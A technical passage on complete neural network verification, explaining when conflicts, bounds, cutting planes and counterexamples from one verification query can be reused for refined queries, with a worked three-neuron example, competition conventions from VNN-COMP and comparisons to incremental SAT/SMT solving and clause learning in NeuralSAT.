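A search for the robustness radius starts from one radius at which the property holds and a larger one at which it fails. The program queries a radius between them, usually the midpoint. The queried radius replaces the lower end if the result is UNSAT and the upper end if it is SAT. The search stops when the gap between the ends is no larger than the chosen precision. On the example network, starting from 0.6 and 1.4 with a precision of 0.1, the program queries 1.0 (SAT), 0.8 (UNSAT) and 0.9 (UNSAT), which places the robustness radius between 0.9 and 1.0.

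In Elsaleh and colleagues' version, a SAT answer lowers the upper end to the counterexample's distance from the reference input, which may be less than the radius queried. If the verifier had found the counterexample (1.2, 0, 1.2), where y is 3.0, at ε = 1.4, the upper end would have dropped straight to 1.2.

A TIMEOUT moves neither end of the search interval. If the midpoint times out, the program tries a radius a quarter of the way up from the lower end, and if that also times out, one a quarter of the way down from the upper end. Such timeouts are common because running times tend to become prohibitive close to the true radius, as Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*.

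#### Repeated division of the input region

An outer program can also divide the input region between queries. In Elsaleh and colleagues' method, the program first gives the verifier the whole region with a short time limit (5 seconds in their tests). If the verifier times out, the program halves the widest input range and queries each half with a limit 1.5 times as long. It keeps dividing the regions that time out until every part has an answer or the total time runs out.

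#### Explanations

An explanation in this literature is a set of input features, such as pixels, whose values guarantee the predicted class however the other features change. To find a small set, a program lets some features vary and uses the verifier to check whether the class can change. UNSAT means that it cannot, so those features can be left out of the explanation.

Elsaleh and colleagues free features in groups. If a group fails, the program halves it and tries again with fewer free features, so the input region shrinks. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) also begins with groups but switches to single features once a query for one feature fails. Each feature that passes stays free for the next query, so the region grows. If freeing a feature produces a counterexample, the program returns that feature to its original value and frees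 the next one, so the new region neither contains the old one nor lies inside it.

These two procedures solve nearly the same problem but need different rules for reusing results. The order in which a program runs its queries can therefore determine how much of the earlier search it can reuse.

#### Training loops and updated networks

In a train-and-verify loop, the verifier looks for inputs at which a network breaks a requirement, and training then uses these counterexamples to correct the network. Elsaleh and colleagues took 680 queries from a loop that trains a network to serve as a certificate that a controller will bring a spacecraft to its docking target while avoiding unsafe states. Each round of training changes the network's weights, so Elsaleh and colleagues reuse conflicts only between the subregions of a single query.

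Networks also change after training. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, list quantization (storing weights with less precision), pruning (removing some weights) and fine-tuning to repair mistakes. A software update often changes a small part of a large program, but most of these network updates change weights across one or more whole layers, so an incremental verifier can't simply recheck the edited part.

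### Refinement

Elsaleh and colleagues identify a case in which every conflict stays valid. Let q1 = (X1, Y1) and q2 = (X2, Y2) be queries on the same network f. Then q2 is a refinement of q1 if

X2 ⊆ X1 and Y2 ⊆ Y1

A new query refines an earlier one if it allows no additional inputs and counts no additional outputs as bad. Examples are a robustness query with a smaller radius around the same input, a query on half of an earlier region, and an explanation query that frees only some of the features freed before.

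The lemma states that infeasibility carries over to refinements. If no input in X1 has the phases ℓ1, …, ℓk and an output in Y1, then no input in X2 has those phases and an output in Y2.

Suppose, for contradiction, that some x in X2 has all k phases and f(x) is in Y2. Since X2 is contained in X1 and Y2 is contained in Y1, x is in X1 and f(x) is in Y1. The network is the same, so x has the same phases in both queries. But then x is an input that q1 had ruled out.

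Every conflict for q1 is therefore a conflict for q2. The proof does not depend on how the verifier found the conflict, so the splitting rule or bounding method can change. The proof assumes that the conflict is correct, so if a rounding error produces a false one, every query that reuses it could get a wrong answer.

The same reasoning covers neuron bounds and cutting planes, because a statement that holds for every input in X1 also holds for every input in X2. Bosman and colleagues conclude that everything computed at one radius remains valid at a smaller one, though it may be looser than necessary.

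The example shows how much this looseness can matter. At ε = 1.1, the cutting plane is ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) ≤ x1 + 1.1. It still holds at ε = 0.9, where a fresh one would have 0.9 on the right. With the old constraint, the root bound at ε = 0.9 is

0.9 + 1.1 + 0.45 = 2.45

A fresh constraint would give a bound of 2.25, and the plain relaxation gives 3.15. The inherited constraint is loose, but the verifier can still use it to prove the property in one bounding call. With an older constraint from ε = 1.2, the bound would be 2.55 and the verifier would have to split.

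### Why a larger region breaks conflicts

The lemma does not work in the other direction. The search at ε = 0.9 produced these six conflicts:

- {¬r3, ¬r1}
- {¬r3, r1, ¬r2}
- {¬r3, r1, r2}
- {r3, ¬r1}
- {r3, r1, ¬r2}
- {r3, r1, r2}

Together they exclude all eight combinations of phases. This is correct at ε = 0.9, where the query is UNSAT. At ε = 1.1, however, the input (1.1, 0, 1.1) makes all three neurons active and gives

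y = 1.1 + 1.1 + 0.55 = 2.75

which is a bad output. A verifier that imported the six conflicts would find that no combination of phases remained, and it could return UNSAT for a query whose answer is SAT.

This mistake might go unnoticed because the verifier of Elsaleh and colleagues checks for a counterexample before it uses inherited conflicts. In the example, the relaxation's worst input at the root is the counterexample (1.1, 0, 1.1), so a verifier that tested it first would correctly return SAT. On a network where the first candidate is spurious, the verifier would go on to use the conflicts and report a false proof. Their radius search avoids this by inheriting conflicts only from larger radii.

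#### What a recheck can recover

Three of the six conflicts, those that contain ¬r3, still hold at ε = 1.1 because the output is at most 2ε, or 2.2, when neuron 3 is inactive. The other three fail because their cases now contain outputs of 2.75. The verifier can find this out by bounding each leaf again at the new radius. The three ¬r3 leaves close, and the first r3 leaf it tries gives a real counterexample.

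A conflict can also remain true when its old proof no longer works. At ε = 0.8, the relaxation gives ¬r3 a bound of 2.40 and closes it in one call, which gives the conflict {¬r3}. This conflict is still true at ε = 0.9, where the largest real output with neuron 3 inactive is 1.80. But the relaxation's bound is now 2.70, which is too high to close ¬r3 in one call. The 11-call search took five calls to prove the same conflict.

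Some rechecks need almost no computation if the verifier reuses solver data. Bosman and colleagues use a property of linear programs that lets a solver update an old bound when only the constants in the constraints change. At the leaf (r1, r2, r3), for instance, the output is 2·x1 + 0.5·x3. Applying the multipliers 2 and 0.5 to the limits x1 ≤ ε and x3 ≤ ε gives a bound of 2.5ε. The verifier can insert ε = 1.1 and get 2.75 without solving the linear program again. At leaves with ambiguous neurons, a new radius may also change the slopes of the triangles, which requires more computation.

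#### Extending a proof without a search

The old UNSAT answer also remains true for the old inputs, so in principle only the added inputs need checking. In the example, the region between the boxes for ε = 0.9 and ε = 1.1 can be cut into six smaller boxes, two for each input dimension. This method is unattractive for a 32 × 32 color image because it would produce 6,144 boxes.

*Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) gives two conditions under which a proof covers a larger region without a new search of the whole network. One condition uses a Lipschitz constant, a number ℓ such that moving the input by a distance κ changes the output by at most ℓκ. If the old proof leaves a margin of more than ℓκ, the property also holds for every input within κ of the old region.

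The example network has ℓ = 2.5 if distance means the largest change in any one input. The leaves at ε = 0.9 prove y ≤ 2.25, so for a radius of 0.9 + κ

y ≤ 2.25 + 2.5κ

This stays below 2.5 as long as κ is below 0.1. One proof at 0.9 therefore covers every radius below 1.0, the whole safe range. It covers the full range because the output actually rises at a rate of 2.5 toward the worst corner. On deep networks, the constants a program can compute are often far above the actual rate of change, so the permitted κ may be tiny.

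The other condition uses stored bounds on the layers. Cheng and Yan give an example with two inputs, each in [−1, 1], and a neuron in the second layer whose stored range is [0, 12]. If both inputs can rise to 1.1, simple interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 12.4, which is outside the stored range. An exact calculation over the first two layers shows that the neuron never exceeds 6.2. The stored range still covers the neuron's values, so the rest of the old proof applies unchanged. This works because the stored range was very loose. A verifier that stored only the tightest bounds would leave less room for a larger input region.

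### When inherited conflicts help

If the list of phases in the lemma is empty, the lemma implies that any refinement of an UNSAT query is also UNSAT, so the verifier needs no conflicts or search to answer it. All six conflicts from ε = 0.9 are valid at ε = 0.8, but they are useless there because the answer is already known. A program that stores its answers should check for this case before calling the verifier.

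SAT answers carry over in the opposite direction. A counterexample remains in the region when the region grows, so every larger region with the same bad outputs is also SAT.

Inherited conflicts can therefore save work only when the earlier query ended in SAT or TIMEOUT and the new query is a refinement of it. The three procedures of Elsaleh and colleagues all fit this pattern:

- In the radius search, every new radius is above all the radii already proved safe. Any earlier query at a larger radius must have ended in SAT or TIMEOUT.
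- With repeated division, the program divides a region only after a TIMEOUT. Both halves inherit the conflicts of the regions that contain them, but neither half inherits from the other.
- In the search for explanations, the program passes on conflicts only after SAT or TIMEOUT, when it tries a smaller group of free features.

How much of a SAT query's search can be reused depends on how long it took to find the counterexample. In the radius search on the example network, the query at ε = 1.0 ends after one call and has no closed leaves, so the queries at 0.8 and 0.9 have nothing to reuse from it. The query at 0.9 can't use the conflicts from 0.8 either, because its region is larger. Conflict reuse therefore saves no work in this series, even though the queries are nearly identical.

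The more leaves a search closes before it finds a counterexample, the more conflicts later queries can reuse. If an adversarial attack finds the counterexample before branching, the verifier records no conflicts, so as attacks improve, timeouts probably become the more important source. A timed-out search doesn't settle the whole query, but each leaf it closed is still a valid proof for that part of the query. Elsaleh and colleagues found that reuse cut average time by 26% for the radius search and 47% for repeated division, so searches on real networks often produce conflicts that later queries can use.

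### Different bad outputs

The same rules apply when the input region stays fixed and the set of bad outputs changes. If the threshold in the example rises from 2.5 to 2.6, fewer outputs are bad and the new query is a refinement. If it falls to 2.0 at ε = 0.9, more outputs are bad and the conflicts may no longer hold. The three leaves with neuron 3 inactive have stored bounds of 1.80, below the new threshold, so the verifier can keep their conflicts without another bounding call. The other three leaves have bounds of 2.25, above it, so they no longer close.

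A classifier with ten classes has nine possible wrong labels. A conflict for the query about all nine also holds for the query about any one of them. A conflict for a single wrong label does not carry over to another, because its proof may depend on which label the verifier was trying to rule out.

Some conflicts do not depend on the output. If x1 is at least 0.1, neurons 1 and 2 cannot both be inactive, because z1 + z2 = 2·x1 is positive. The conflict {¬r1, ¬r2} therefore holds for every choice of bad outputs. It also holds for any ranges of x2 and x3, because x2 cancels in the sum and x3 does not appear.

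Such a conflict can hold for two queries even when neither is a refinement of the other. If a program divides the example's input region along x1, the conflict holds in both the slice from 0.45 to 0.675 and the slice from 0.675 to 0.9, because x1 is above 0.1 in each. To reuse the conflict this way, the verifier would have to store the condition x1 ≥ 0.1 with it. The method of Elsaleh and colleagues records only which query a conflict came from, so it would not reuse the conflict here.

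A linear program can supply the condition, because when its constraints contradict each other, the solver can return multipliers that show which ones are responsible. Here the responsible constraints are z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≤ 0 and x1 ≥ 0.1, which do not include the output constraint. The practical value of such output-independent conflicts is less certain. The one in the example excludes a case in which y never exceeds 0.45, which the relaxation would close easily anyway. They probably help more in deep networks, where a contradiction between early neurons could tighten the bounds on many later ones.

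### Changed weights

When the weights change, r1 still refers to the same neuron, but a different set of inputs may activate it. The proof of the lemma then fails because it relies on x having the same phases in both queries. Suppose an update raises neuron 3's output weight from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example. At ε = 0.9, the input (0.9, 0, 0.9) now gives 1.8 + 0.72 = 2.52, a bad output, so the old conflict {r1, r2, r3} no longer holds.

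If the weight rises only to 0.7, the largest output is 2.43 and the property still holds. All six leaves of the old tree close again, but the verifier has to bound them on the new network to establish this. The splits remain usable on any network with the same neurons, because the two phases of a neuron always cover every input. Ugare and colleagues reuse the tree this way, and they prove that the old leaves still close if the change in weights is small enough.

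Cheng and Yan also apply their layer check to changed weights. For each layer, the verifier checks whether the updated layer maps its stored set of possible inputs into the stored set for the next layer. If every layer passes, the old proof covers the new network. The checks are independent, so they can run in parallel. A failed check doesn't show that the property fails, since the stored sets may be too tight for the new weights.

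An old counterexample is the easiest result to recheck. The verifier runs it through the updated network once, and if the output still violates the property, the new query is SAT. This check is a useful first test in a training loop because training on a counterexample does not guarantee that the network will handle it correctly.

### Validity by type of change

In the table below, a smaller region lies entirely inside the old one and a larger region contains all of it. Each column changes only one thing. The entries for neuron bounds assume that the verifier computed the bounds without using the bad-output constraint.

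| Search state | Smaller region | Larger region | Different bad outputs | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of splits | Valid, and closed leaves stay closed | Splits valid, recheck leaves | Splits valid; recheck leaves unless the new set lies inside the old one | Splits valid for the same neurons, recheck leaves |
| Conflicts that depend on the output | Valid | Recheck | Valid if the new set lies inside the old one, otherwise recheck | Recheck |
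| Conflicts that do not depend on the output | Valid | Valid if the input limits they use still hold, otherwise recheck | Valid | Valid if the layers they use are unchanged, otherwise recheck |
| Neuron bounds | Valid but possibly loose | Recheck | Valid | Recheck layer by layer |
| Cutting planes | Valid but possibly loose | Recheck | Valid if derived without the output or if the new set lies inside the old one, otherwise recheck | Recheck |
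| Solver data | Old bounds valid | Recalculate bounds | Recalculate bounds | Old bounds lost, multipliers usable as starting values |
| Counterexample | Valid if it lies in the new region, otherwise lost | Valid | Valid if its output is still bad, otherwise lost | Run it through the new network |
| UNSAT answer | Valid | Lost for the added inputs | Valid if the new set lies inside the old one, otherwise lost for the added outputs | Lost unless a recheck succeeds |

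## Why verifiers start each query from scratch

A conflict found for one region stays valid for any region inside it, but most verifiers delete it with the rest of the search state once they have an answer. Elsaleh and colleagues and Bosman and colleagues both note that current tools usually treat every query as a separate task. Ugare and colleagues wrote in 2023 that complete verifiers also had to start again when the network changed slightly, and that developers still relied mainly on test-set accuracy as a result.

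### The same cases ruled out twice

Suppose a radius search on the example network starts from 0.7, where the property holds, and 1.5, where it fails. The first midpoint is 1.1. The query there is SAT, so the upper end drops to 1.1 and the next midpoint is 0.9.

Suppose also that the verifier is as simple as possible. It splits neurons 3, 1 and 2 in that order, always takes the inactive child first, and tests an input on the real network only when every phase is fixed. Its two searches compute these bounds:

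| Trail | ε = 1.1 | ε = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| (root) | 3.85, split | 3.15, split |
| ¬r3 | 3.30, split | 2.70, split |
| ¬r3, ¬r1 | 2.20, closed | 1.80, closed |
| ¬r3, r1 | 3.30, split | 2.70, split |
| ¬r3, r1, ¬r2 | 2.20, closed | 1.80, closed |
| ¬r3, r1, r2 | 2.20, closed | 1.80, closed |
| r3 | 3.85, split | 3.15, split |
| r3, ¬r1 | 2.75, split | 2.25, closed |
| r3, ¬r1, ¬r2 | 0.55, closed | not visited |
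| r3, ¬r1, r2 | 2.75, counterexample | not visited |
| r3, r1 | not visited | 3.15, split |
| r3, r1, ¬r2 | not visited | 2.25, closed |
| r3, r1, r2 | not visited | 2.25, closed |

At ε = 1.1, the verifier makes five calls on the ¬r3 half, which contains no bad output, before it finds the counterexample (1.1, −1.1, 1.1) in the other half. At ε = 0.9, it bounds the same five nodes again and reaches the same conclusion. These repeated calls are unnecessary because the smaller box lies inside the larger one. The other six calls at 0.9 produce new information, because at 1.1 the bounds for the root, r3 and (r3, ¬r1) were too high to rule anything out, and the search ended before it reached (r3, r1).

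The repetition continues if the program computes the radius more precisely. With a precision of 0.001, it runs ten queries, all at radii between 0.9 and 1.1, and each query makes five calls on the ¬r3 half. Together the queries make 108 calls, and 45 of them repeat a proof from the first query.

Several facts about tools and searches help explain why verifiers start each query from scratch. These facts are documented or can be proved, but we are mostly inferring that they led developers to discard search state, because papers on verifiers tend to describe what a tool stores and not why it discards the rest.

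### Competition rules and file formats

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, defines an instance as one property, one network and one time limit. The organizers run each tool through a script that receives these three things and nothing about earlier instances. *VNN-COMP 2023 Report* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) gives the same definition, so the convention is at least three years old.

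The 2026 edition had 3,618 instances on 553 networks, an average of more than six per network. On the image and text benchmarks, however, queries on the same network typically concern different images or sentences, so neither input region contains the other. Even a tool that kept all its conflicts could safely reuse few of them.

Tools gain little in the competition's scoring by reusing work from earlier queries. Ladner and colleagues gave every correct answer within the time limit the same number of points, so reuse would have raised a tool's score only where it turned a TIMEOUT into an answer. They also measured each tool's startup time and adjusted the time limits to account for it, so a tool lost nothing in the competition by restarting for each instance. Startup took from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 for ACT, with 5.6 for the winner, α,β-CROWN. A user who ran the ten-query radius search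 through the same script would wait 56 seconds in total for α,β-CROWN to start ten times.

The competition rules don't seem to prevent a tool from saving results. SobolBox, the entrant that estimates output ranges from samples, caches its samples and output bounds across runs, though it has no search tree to save. The organizers list a batch-processing mode only as an idea for future competitions.

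The standard language for verification queries, defined in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), also makes each query self-contained. A query consists of a version number, one or more networks and a list of assertions about their inputs and outputs. The language has no command for withdrawing an assertion or asking a follow-up question. Version 1.0 was a subset of SMT-LIB, a language for logic solvers, and left out SMT-LIB's commands for doing so.

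The new standard also includes a common command-line interface for calling verifiers. Ladner and colleagues plan to adopt it next year, according to the announcement, *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. Existing tools have similar interfaces. The documentation for the verifier NeVer2, *Command-line interface*, describes a command that takes one network, one property and an optional time limit. A second command accepts a list of instances but applies the time limit to each run separately.

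A program could avoid some of this by putting several input regions into one file, since the format allows "or" between them. The verifier would then give a single answer for all the regions. This doesn't help a radius search, which needs the answer at one radius before it can choose the next.

These conventions probably explain why developers of competition tools don't add reuse, but they can't be the only reason. Marabou also has a Python interface that lets a program build a query in memory and solve it without any files, but Elsaleh and colleagues still had to add conflict reuse to Marabou themselves.

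### Preprocessing and solver state

Wu and colleagues explain that Marabou rewrites the user's query in several passes before searching it. It computes bounds for the neurons, and where those bounds fix a ReLU's phase, it replaces the ReLU with a linear constraint. It merges variables that are always equal, removes variables that can take only one value, and renumbers the rest. It keeps a map from the old numbers to the new ones so that it can report a counterexample in the original variables.

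Two similar queries can therefore look different after preprocessing. For example, an explanation query holds some pixels at their original values, and the preprocessor removes these pixels as constants. If the next query frees one of them, that pixel becomes a variable again, and other variables may be renumbered. A conflict stored under the old numbers could then refer to the wrong neuron.

A verifier can solve this problem by storing each phase under the neuron's position in the original network. If preprocessing has fixed a neuron's phase in the new query, the verifier can shorten or delete the conflict. Suppose an earlier query used ε = 0.9, and x3 in the example now ranges over [0.1, 0.9]. Neuron 3 is then always active, so the conflict {r3, r1, r2} becomes {r1, r2}, and the verifier can delete {¬r3, ¬r1}.

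Marabou saves and restores state, but only within a single search. It keeps variable bounds and phases in data structures that track the current depth in the tree and automatically restore earlier values when the search backtracks. Marabou also expresses each split as a change to a variable's bounds, so it doesn't have to add equations during the search. Adding an equation would require recomputing the tableau, the table of equations that its linear programming solver uses. Wu and colleagues found that avoiding this cut the solver's running time by more than half.

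The same design could support a series of queries with shrinking radii, because going from 1.1 to 0.9 also changes only bounds. Elsaleh and colleagues added two commands to Marabou that let it keep the encoded network between queries instead of initializing the solver again. The "push" command locks the current constraints so that a program can add more on top, and "pop" removes the additions. Marabou loses its state by default because of how it stores it, but this design didn't fundamentally prevent reuse.

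The more serious obstacle may be the programming required. Bosman and colleagues tested warm starts in a separate solver because building them into a leading verifier would take significant engineering and could make the effect of warm starts harder to isolate. Ugare and colleagues note that verifiers use different splitting rules, so a general method has to work with several.

A team that wanted to test reuse in a fast verifier would probably need less time now than in 2023. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, an AI coding tool, to create the verifier Vibecheck in two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition. The comparison is rough, since writing a new tool is a different job from changing a large existing one.

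### Why a full trail is useless in its own tree

Developers of single-query verifiers have a good mathematical reason not to store conflicts. A conflict that consists of a closed leaf's whole trail can never rule out another node in the same tree.

To prove this, let L be the closed leaf and let N be any node that the verifier processes later. The conflict rules out N only if every phase on L's trail also holds at N. N can't lie below L, because the verifier never splits a closed leaf. It can't lie above L either, because the verifier processed every node above L before reaching L. The paths from the root to L and N must therefore separate at a node where the verifier split some neuron j, with r_j on one path and ¬r_j on the other. L's trail thus contains a phase that is false at N, so the conflict doesn't rule out N.

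The conflict can't help settle any other neuron's phase at N either. Written as a clause, it requires at least one neuron's phase to differ from its phase on L's trail. Neuron j's phase already differs at N, so the clause is already satisfied.

In the 11-call search, for example, the verifier closes (¬r3, ¬r1) at call 3. Of the eight nodes it visits afterward, three have neuron 1 active and five have neuron 3 active, so the conflict {¬r3, ¬r1} matches none of them. The proof works for any splitting rule and any order of visits, as long as the verifier splits only on neurons.

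The argument no longer applies when a new query starts a new tree. At ε = 0.9 the simple verifier reaches (¬r3, ¬r1) again, and this node exactly matches the conflict found at ε = 1.1. The conflict is now of some use, although it had none in the search that found it. Experiments on isolated queries can't show this benefit.

The proof also shows that the method of Elsaleh and colleagues is slightly inefficient. They don't shorten their conflicts, and they add each new one to the current query's solver as well as saving it for later. When a conflict is a full trail, adding it to the current query takes time and can't prune anything.

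A conflict that leaves out unnecessary phases can apply to other branches, and some verifiers, such as NeuralSAT, learn conflicts during a single search. In 2024, Wu and colleagues described their work on Marabou's state handling as a step toward full clause learning.

### Queries that widen the region

A verifier can always safely discard what it learned from earlier queries, whereas old conflicts may not hold when the region grows. Some analyses only ever enlarge the region. A program that raises the radius in steps until the property fails can't reuse conflicts from earlier queries, and neither can an explanation search that frees one pixel at a time.

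A binary search both raises and lowers the radius. In the example, the next radius after 1.1 and 0.9 is 1.0, so a verifier that stored only its latest search would have the wrong one.

VNN-COMP also penalizes mistakes heavily, since one wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones. Developers who can't be sure how two queries are related have good reason to start with an empty tree.

Checking whether one query refines another takes very little computation. A program can tell whether one input box lies inside another by comparing the two ends of each input's range. For a 32 × 32 color image, that means 6,144 comparisons, far fewer operations than a bounding call requires. The other conditions for a refinement are trivial to check if the network and the output constraints haven't changed. But a verifier started from a script has no earlier query to compare with. The program that runs the series does,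 and Elsaleh and colleagues let it specify which earlier queries the verifier may inherit from.

### Counterexamples found before the search

The 45 repeated calls in the radius search depend on an unusually simple verifier. The standard search loop tests the relaxation's worst input at every open node, and when ε = 1.1 it finds a counterexample at the root. The search then ends after one call instead of ten, with no closed leaves to save.

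Over the ten-query series, this test reduces the total from 108 calls to 90. The verifier still works through the ¬r3 half eight times, once for each UNSAT query, but the two SAT queries now produce no conflicts, so there is nothing valid to carry over. Improving a verifier can therefore reduce the information available for later queries to reuse.

Results from the 2026 competition suggest that early counterexamples are common. SuperSimple, which runs an attack and never splits, found 1,007 counterexamples in the main track, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, so most of the counterexamples found there probably didn't require a search tree. The gap between the two tools was much wider for UNSAT answers, at 544 to 1,982.

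Elsaleh and colleagues saw a similar effect when they computed explanations for 1,000 traffic sign images. Only 70 of the images produced any conflicts in queries that ended in SAT or TIMEOUT. The other 930 had nothing to reuse, and the researchers left them out of their comparison. A developer who tried conflict reuse on all 1,000 images might reasonably have concluded that it wasn't worth the effort.

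SoundnessBench, one of the competition's benchmarks, is an exception. It contains counterexamples designed to be hard for attacks to find, so a verifier may close many leaves before finding one. But the benchmark is synthetic, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

### Storage and lookup

Conflicts take up little memory. A conflict with 30 phases at four bytes each takes 120 bytes, so a million of them fit into 120 megabytes. Neuron bounds need much more space. Two four-byte bounds for each of 10,000 neurons take 80 kilobytes per node, or 80 gigabytes for a million nodes. The machine that most teams chose for the 2026 competition has 128 gigabytes of main memory and 24 gigabytes on its GPU. A verifier could easily keep every conflict but would have to choose which bounds to keep.

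Looking up conflicts also takes time. After bounding a node that stays open, the verifier of Elsaleh and colleagues calls a separate solver, CaDiCaL, to compare the node's phases with the stored conflicts. In the explanation task, the version without reuse was sometimes slightly ahead during the first 20 seconds, which Elsaleh and colleagues attribute to the time spent recording conflicts early on. After that, the version with reuse generally found small explanations sooner. For queries that take only a few seconds, the overhead may well exceed the benefit.

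These measurements come from Marabou, which runs on CPUs. The lookup might be a bigger problem in a verifier that bounds large batches of subproblems on a GPU, because the GPU could sit idle while a CPU program checks the trails one by one. The Marabou experiments don't test this.

Some verifiers already store much of the necessary data so that their results can be checked. In an optional mode, Marabou records its search tree and, for every closed leaf, a set of multipliers that prove the leaf has no solution. A separate checker then goes through the tree and confirms each step. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring proofs for UNSAT answers is a long-term goal for the competition. If verifiers have to write such proofs anyway, keeping them for the next query will take little extra storage.

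### Incremental SAT and SMT solving

Other automated solvers routinely reuse their results. A SAT (satisfiability) solver looks for true and false values that satisfy a list of logical clauses. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that also contain statements from other areas, such as linear arithmetic. Programs that check software often send these solvers thousands of related queries.

When a SAT solver reaches a contradiction, it combines the clauses responsible into a new clause. For example, it can derive (a ∨ c) from (a ∨ b) and (¬b ∨ c). This learned clause follows from the other two, so it stays valid if the next query adds more clauses.

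Removing a clause is harder, because some learned clauses may depend on it. Solvers handle this with assumptions, which are values that hold for one query only. Suppose a program needs ¬a to apply temporarily. It adds the clause (¬a ∨ ¬s), where s is a new variable that serves as a switch, and tells the solver to assume s is true. Everything the solver derives from this clause contains ¬s. For instance, combining the clause with (a ∨ c) gives (c ∨ ¬s).

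To remove the temporary clause, the program stops assuming s and sets it to false. This makes (c ∨ ¬s) true, so it has no further effect, while (a ∨ c) remains useful. The solver has dropped exactly the results that depended on the removed clause, without comparing the two queries. MiniSat, a SAT solver that Niklas Eén and Niklas Sörensson described in 2004, accepts such assumptions with every query.

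SMT solvers' push and pop commands work on the same principle. Shrinking the radius corresponds to a push, since it only adds tighter limits on the inputs, while enlarging it requires a pop. The annual competition for SMT solvers has long included a track for sequences of related queries, but VNN-COMP still does not.

Reuse was easier to introduce in SAT solvers because they need learned clauses even for a single query. A learned clause usually leaves out most of the choices that led to the contradiction, so it can prune other parts of the same search. SAT solvers therefore already had the machinery to store and look up clauses, and keeping them for the next query took comparatively little extra work. In a verifier that records only full trails, this machinery would help only with later queries.

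SAT and SMT solvers can also record more of what a result depends on than neural network verifiers do. In a neural network verifier, the bound that closes a leaf depends on the input region and the bad outputs, but the verifier records only phases in the conflict. An SMT solver could store the input limit x1 ≥ 0.1 together with the earlier conflict {¬r1, ¬r2}, and the result would hold for any region.

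Preprocessing caused problems for SAT solvers too, because a solver may eliminate a variable that the next query uses. Some solvers let the calling program mark the variables it will need later, and the preprocessor then keeps them. A neural network verifier could protect neurons and inputs in the same way, but the query would be less simplified.

Neural network verification has one difficulty without a close parallel in SAT solving. The relaxation tightens as the region shrinks, so a new query may rule out in one call what previously took several. For example, one call closes the whole ¬r3 half at ε = 0.8, so the three ¬r3 conflicts from ε = 1.1 save no work if the verifier computes bounds before it looks up conflicts.

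Elsaleh and colleagues caution that even in SAT and SMT solving, the benefit of reuse depends strongly on the problem. But each successful reuse may save more time in neural network verification, because a verifier has to compute bounds through the whole network for every subproblem, whereas a SAT solver can work out the consequences of a choice very quickly. One inherited conflict that removes a large subtree can therefore save more time than many failed lookups take.

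## Learning conflicts within a single query

A full trail never matches another node in its own tree, so a conflict can prune the search that found it only by leaving out part of the trail. SAT solvers shorten conflicts before storing them as part of conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), and several neural network verifiers have adopted this method. The verifiers differ in how they find the unnecessary phases and how much computation this takes.

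### How clause learning works

A CDCL solver starts by choosing a value for one variable, which is called a decision. It then performs unit propagation, looking for clauses in which every term but one is already false. The remaining term has to be true, so the solver sets it, which may force further values in other clauses. If propagation makes every term in a clause false, the solver works out which earlier values were responsible and stores a new clause that forbids that combination. It then undoes decisions until the new clause forces a value, sometimes jumping back over many decisions at once.

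In a verifier, the variables are activation phases, and a contradiction can also arise when a bounding call closes a subproblem. A conflict with k phases rules out 1/2^k of all phase combinations, so a conflict with one fewer phase rules out twice as many.

In the 11-call search at ε = 0.9, the verifier closes three leaves in the ¬r3 half. All three have a bound of 1.80, far enough below the threshold of 2.5 that some of their phases turn out to be unnecessary:

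| Trail of the closed leaf | Shortened conflict | Bound for the shortened conflict |
|---|---|---|
| ¬r3, ¬r1 | {¬r1} | 2.25 |
| ¬r3, r1, ¬r2 | {¬r2} | 2.25 |
| ¬r3, r1, r2 | {r1, r2} | 2.25 |

The conflicts {¬r1} and {¬r2} leave only the cases in which neurons 1 and 2 are both active, and {r1, r2} excludes those. The verifier can therefore return UNSAT after call 6 without searching the r3 half.

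Shortening conflicts also takes bounding calls. If the verifier tests each phase by removing it and bounding the rest again, it makes six extra calls, for a total of 12, one more than the search without learning. Combining conflicts avoids three of these calls and reduces the total to nine. Once the verifier has {¬r1}, neuron 1 must be active in any counterexample, so {r1, ¬r2} shrinks to {¬r2} without a new bound. The verifier also doesn't need to test whether {r1, r2} could be shorter, because the query is already settled.

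### Implication graphs and restarts in NeuralSAT

*A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) presents NeuralSAT, a verifier built around this loop. DPLL(T) is the standard architecture of SMT solvers. In NeuralSAT, a SAT procedure chooses the phases, and a second solver uses linear programming and bound propagation to check whether the network can have those phases and still give a bad output. If the bounds settle other neurons' phases, the second solver passes those back to the SAT procedure.

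NeuralSAT records the reason for each phase that propagation sets in an implication graph. Take five neurons a to e, with a meaning active and ¬a inactive, and four clauses:

- ¬a ∨ b
- ¬a ∨ c ∨ e
- ¬b ∨ d
- ¬c ∨ ¬d

Suppose the search chose ¬e as its third decision and a as its sixth. Propagation then sets b, d and c to true, which violates the clause ¬c ∨ ¬d. Tracing the implications backward shows that c came from a and ¬e, while d came from b, which came from a. The conflict therefore depends only on a and ¬e, not on the other four decisions. NeuralSAT returns to the third decision, where ¬e still holds, and the new clause immediately makes neuron a inactive.

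The graph shows how some phases followed from others, but not which decisions a bound depended on when it closed a subproblem. In the ¬r3 half of the example network, every phase on the trails is either a decision or the opposite of a decision that failed, so if NeuralSAT followed the same tree, it would have no basis for dropping ¬r3.

Restarts partly make up for this. After 300 nodes or 50 seconds, NeuralSAT abandons its tree and starts a new one with a different order of splits, keeping the clauses it has learned. A learned conflict may well prune the new tree even if it is a full trail and could not prune the old one.

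Duong and colleagues tested restarts on 60 hard robustness queries for image classifiers, with a limit of 1,800 seconds each. They excluded queries that α,β-CROWN or MN-BaB (the verifier of Ferrari and colleagues) solved within 20 seconds. NeuralSAT proved 58 of the 60 with at most three restarts and 38 without any. The median number of decisions fell by 9%.

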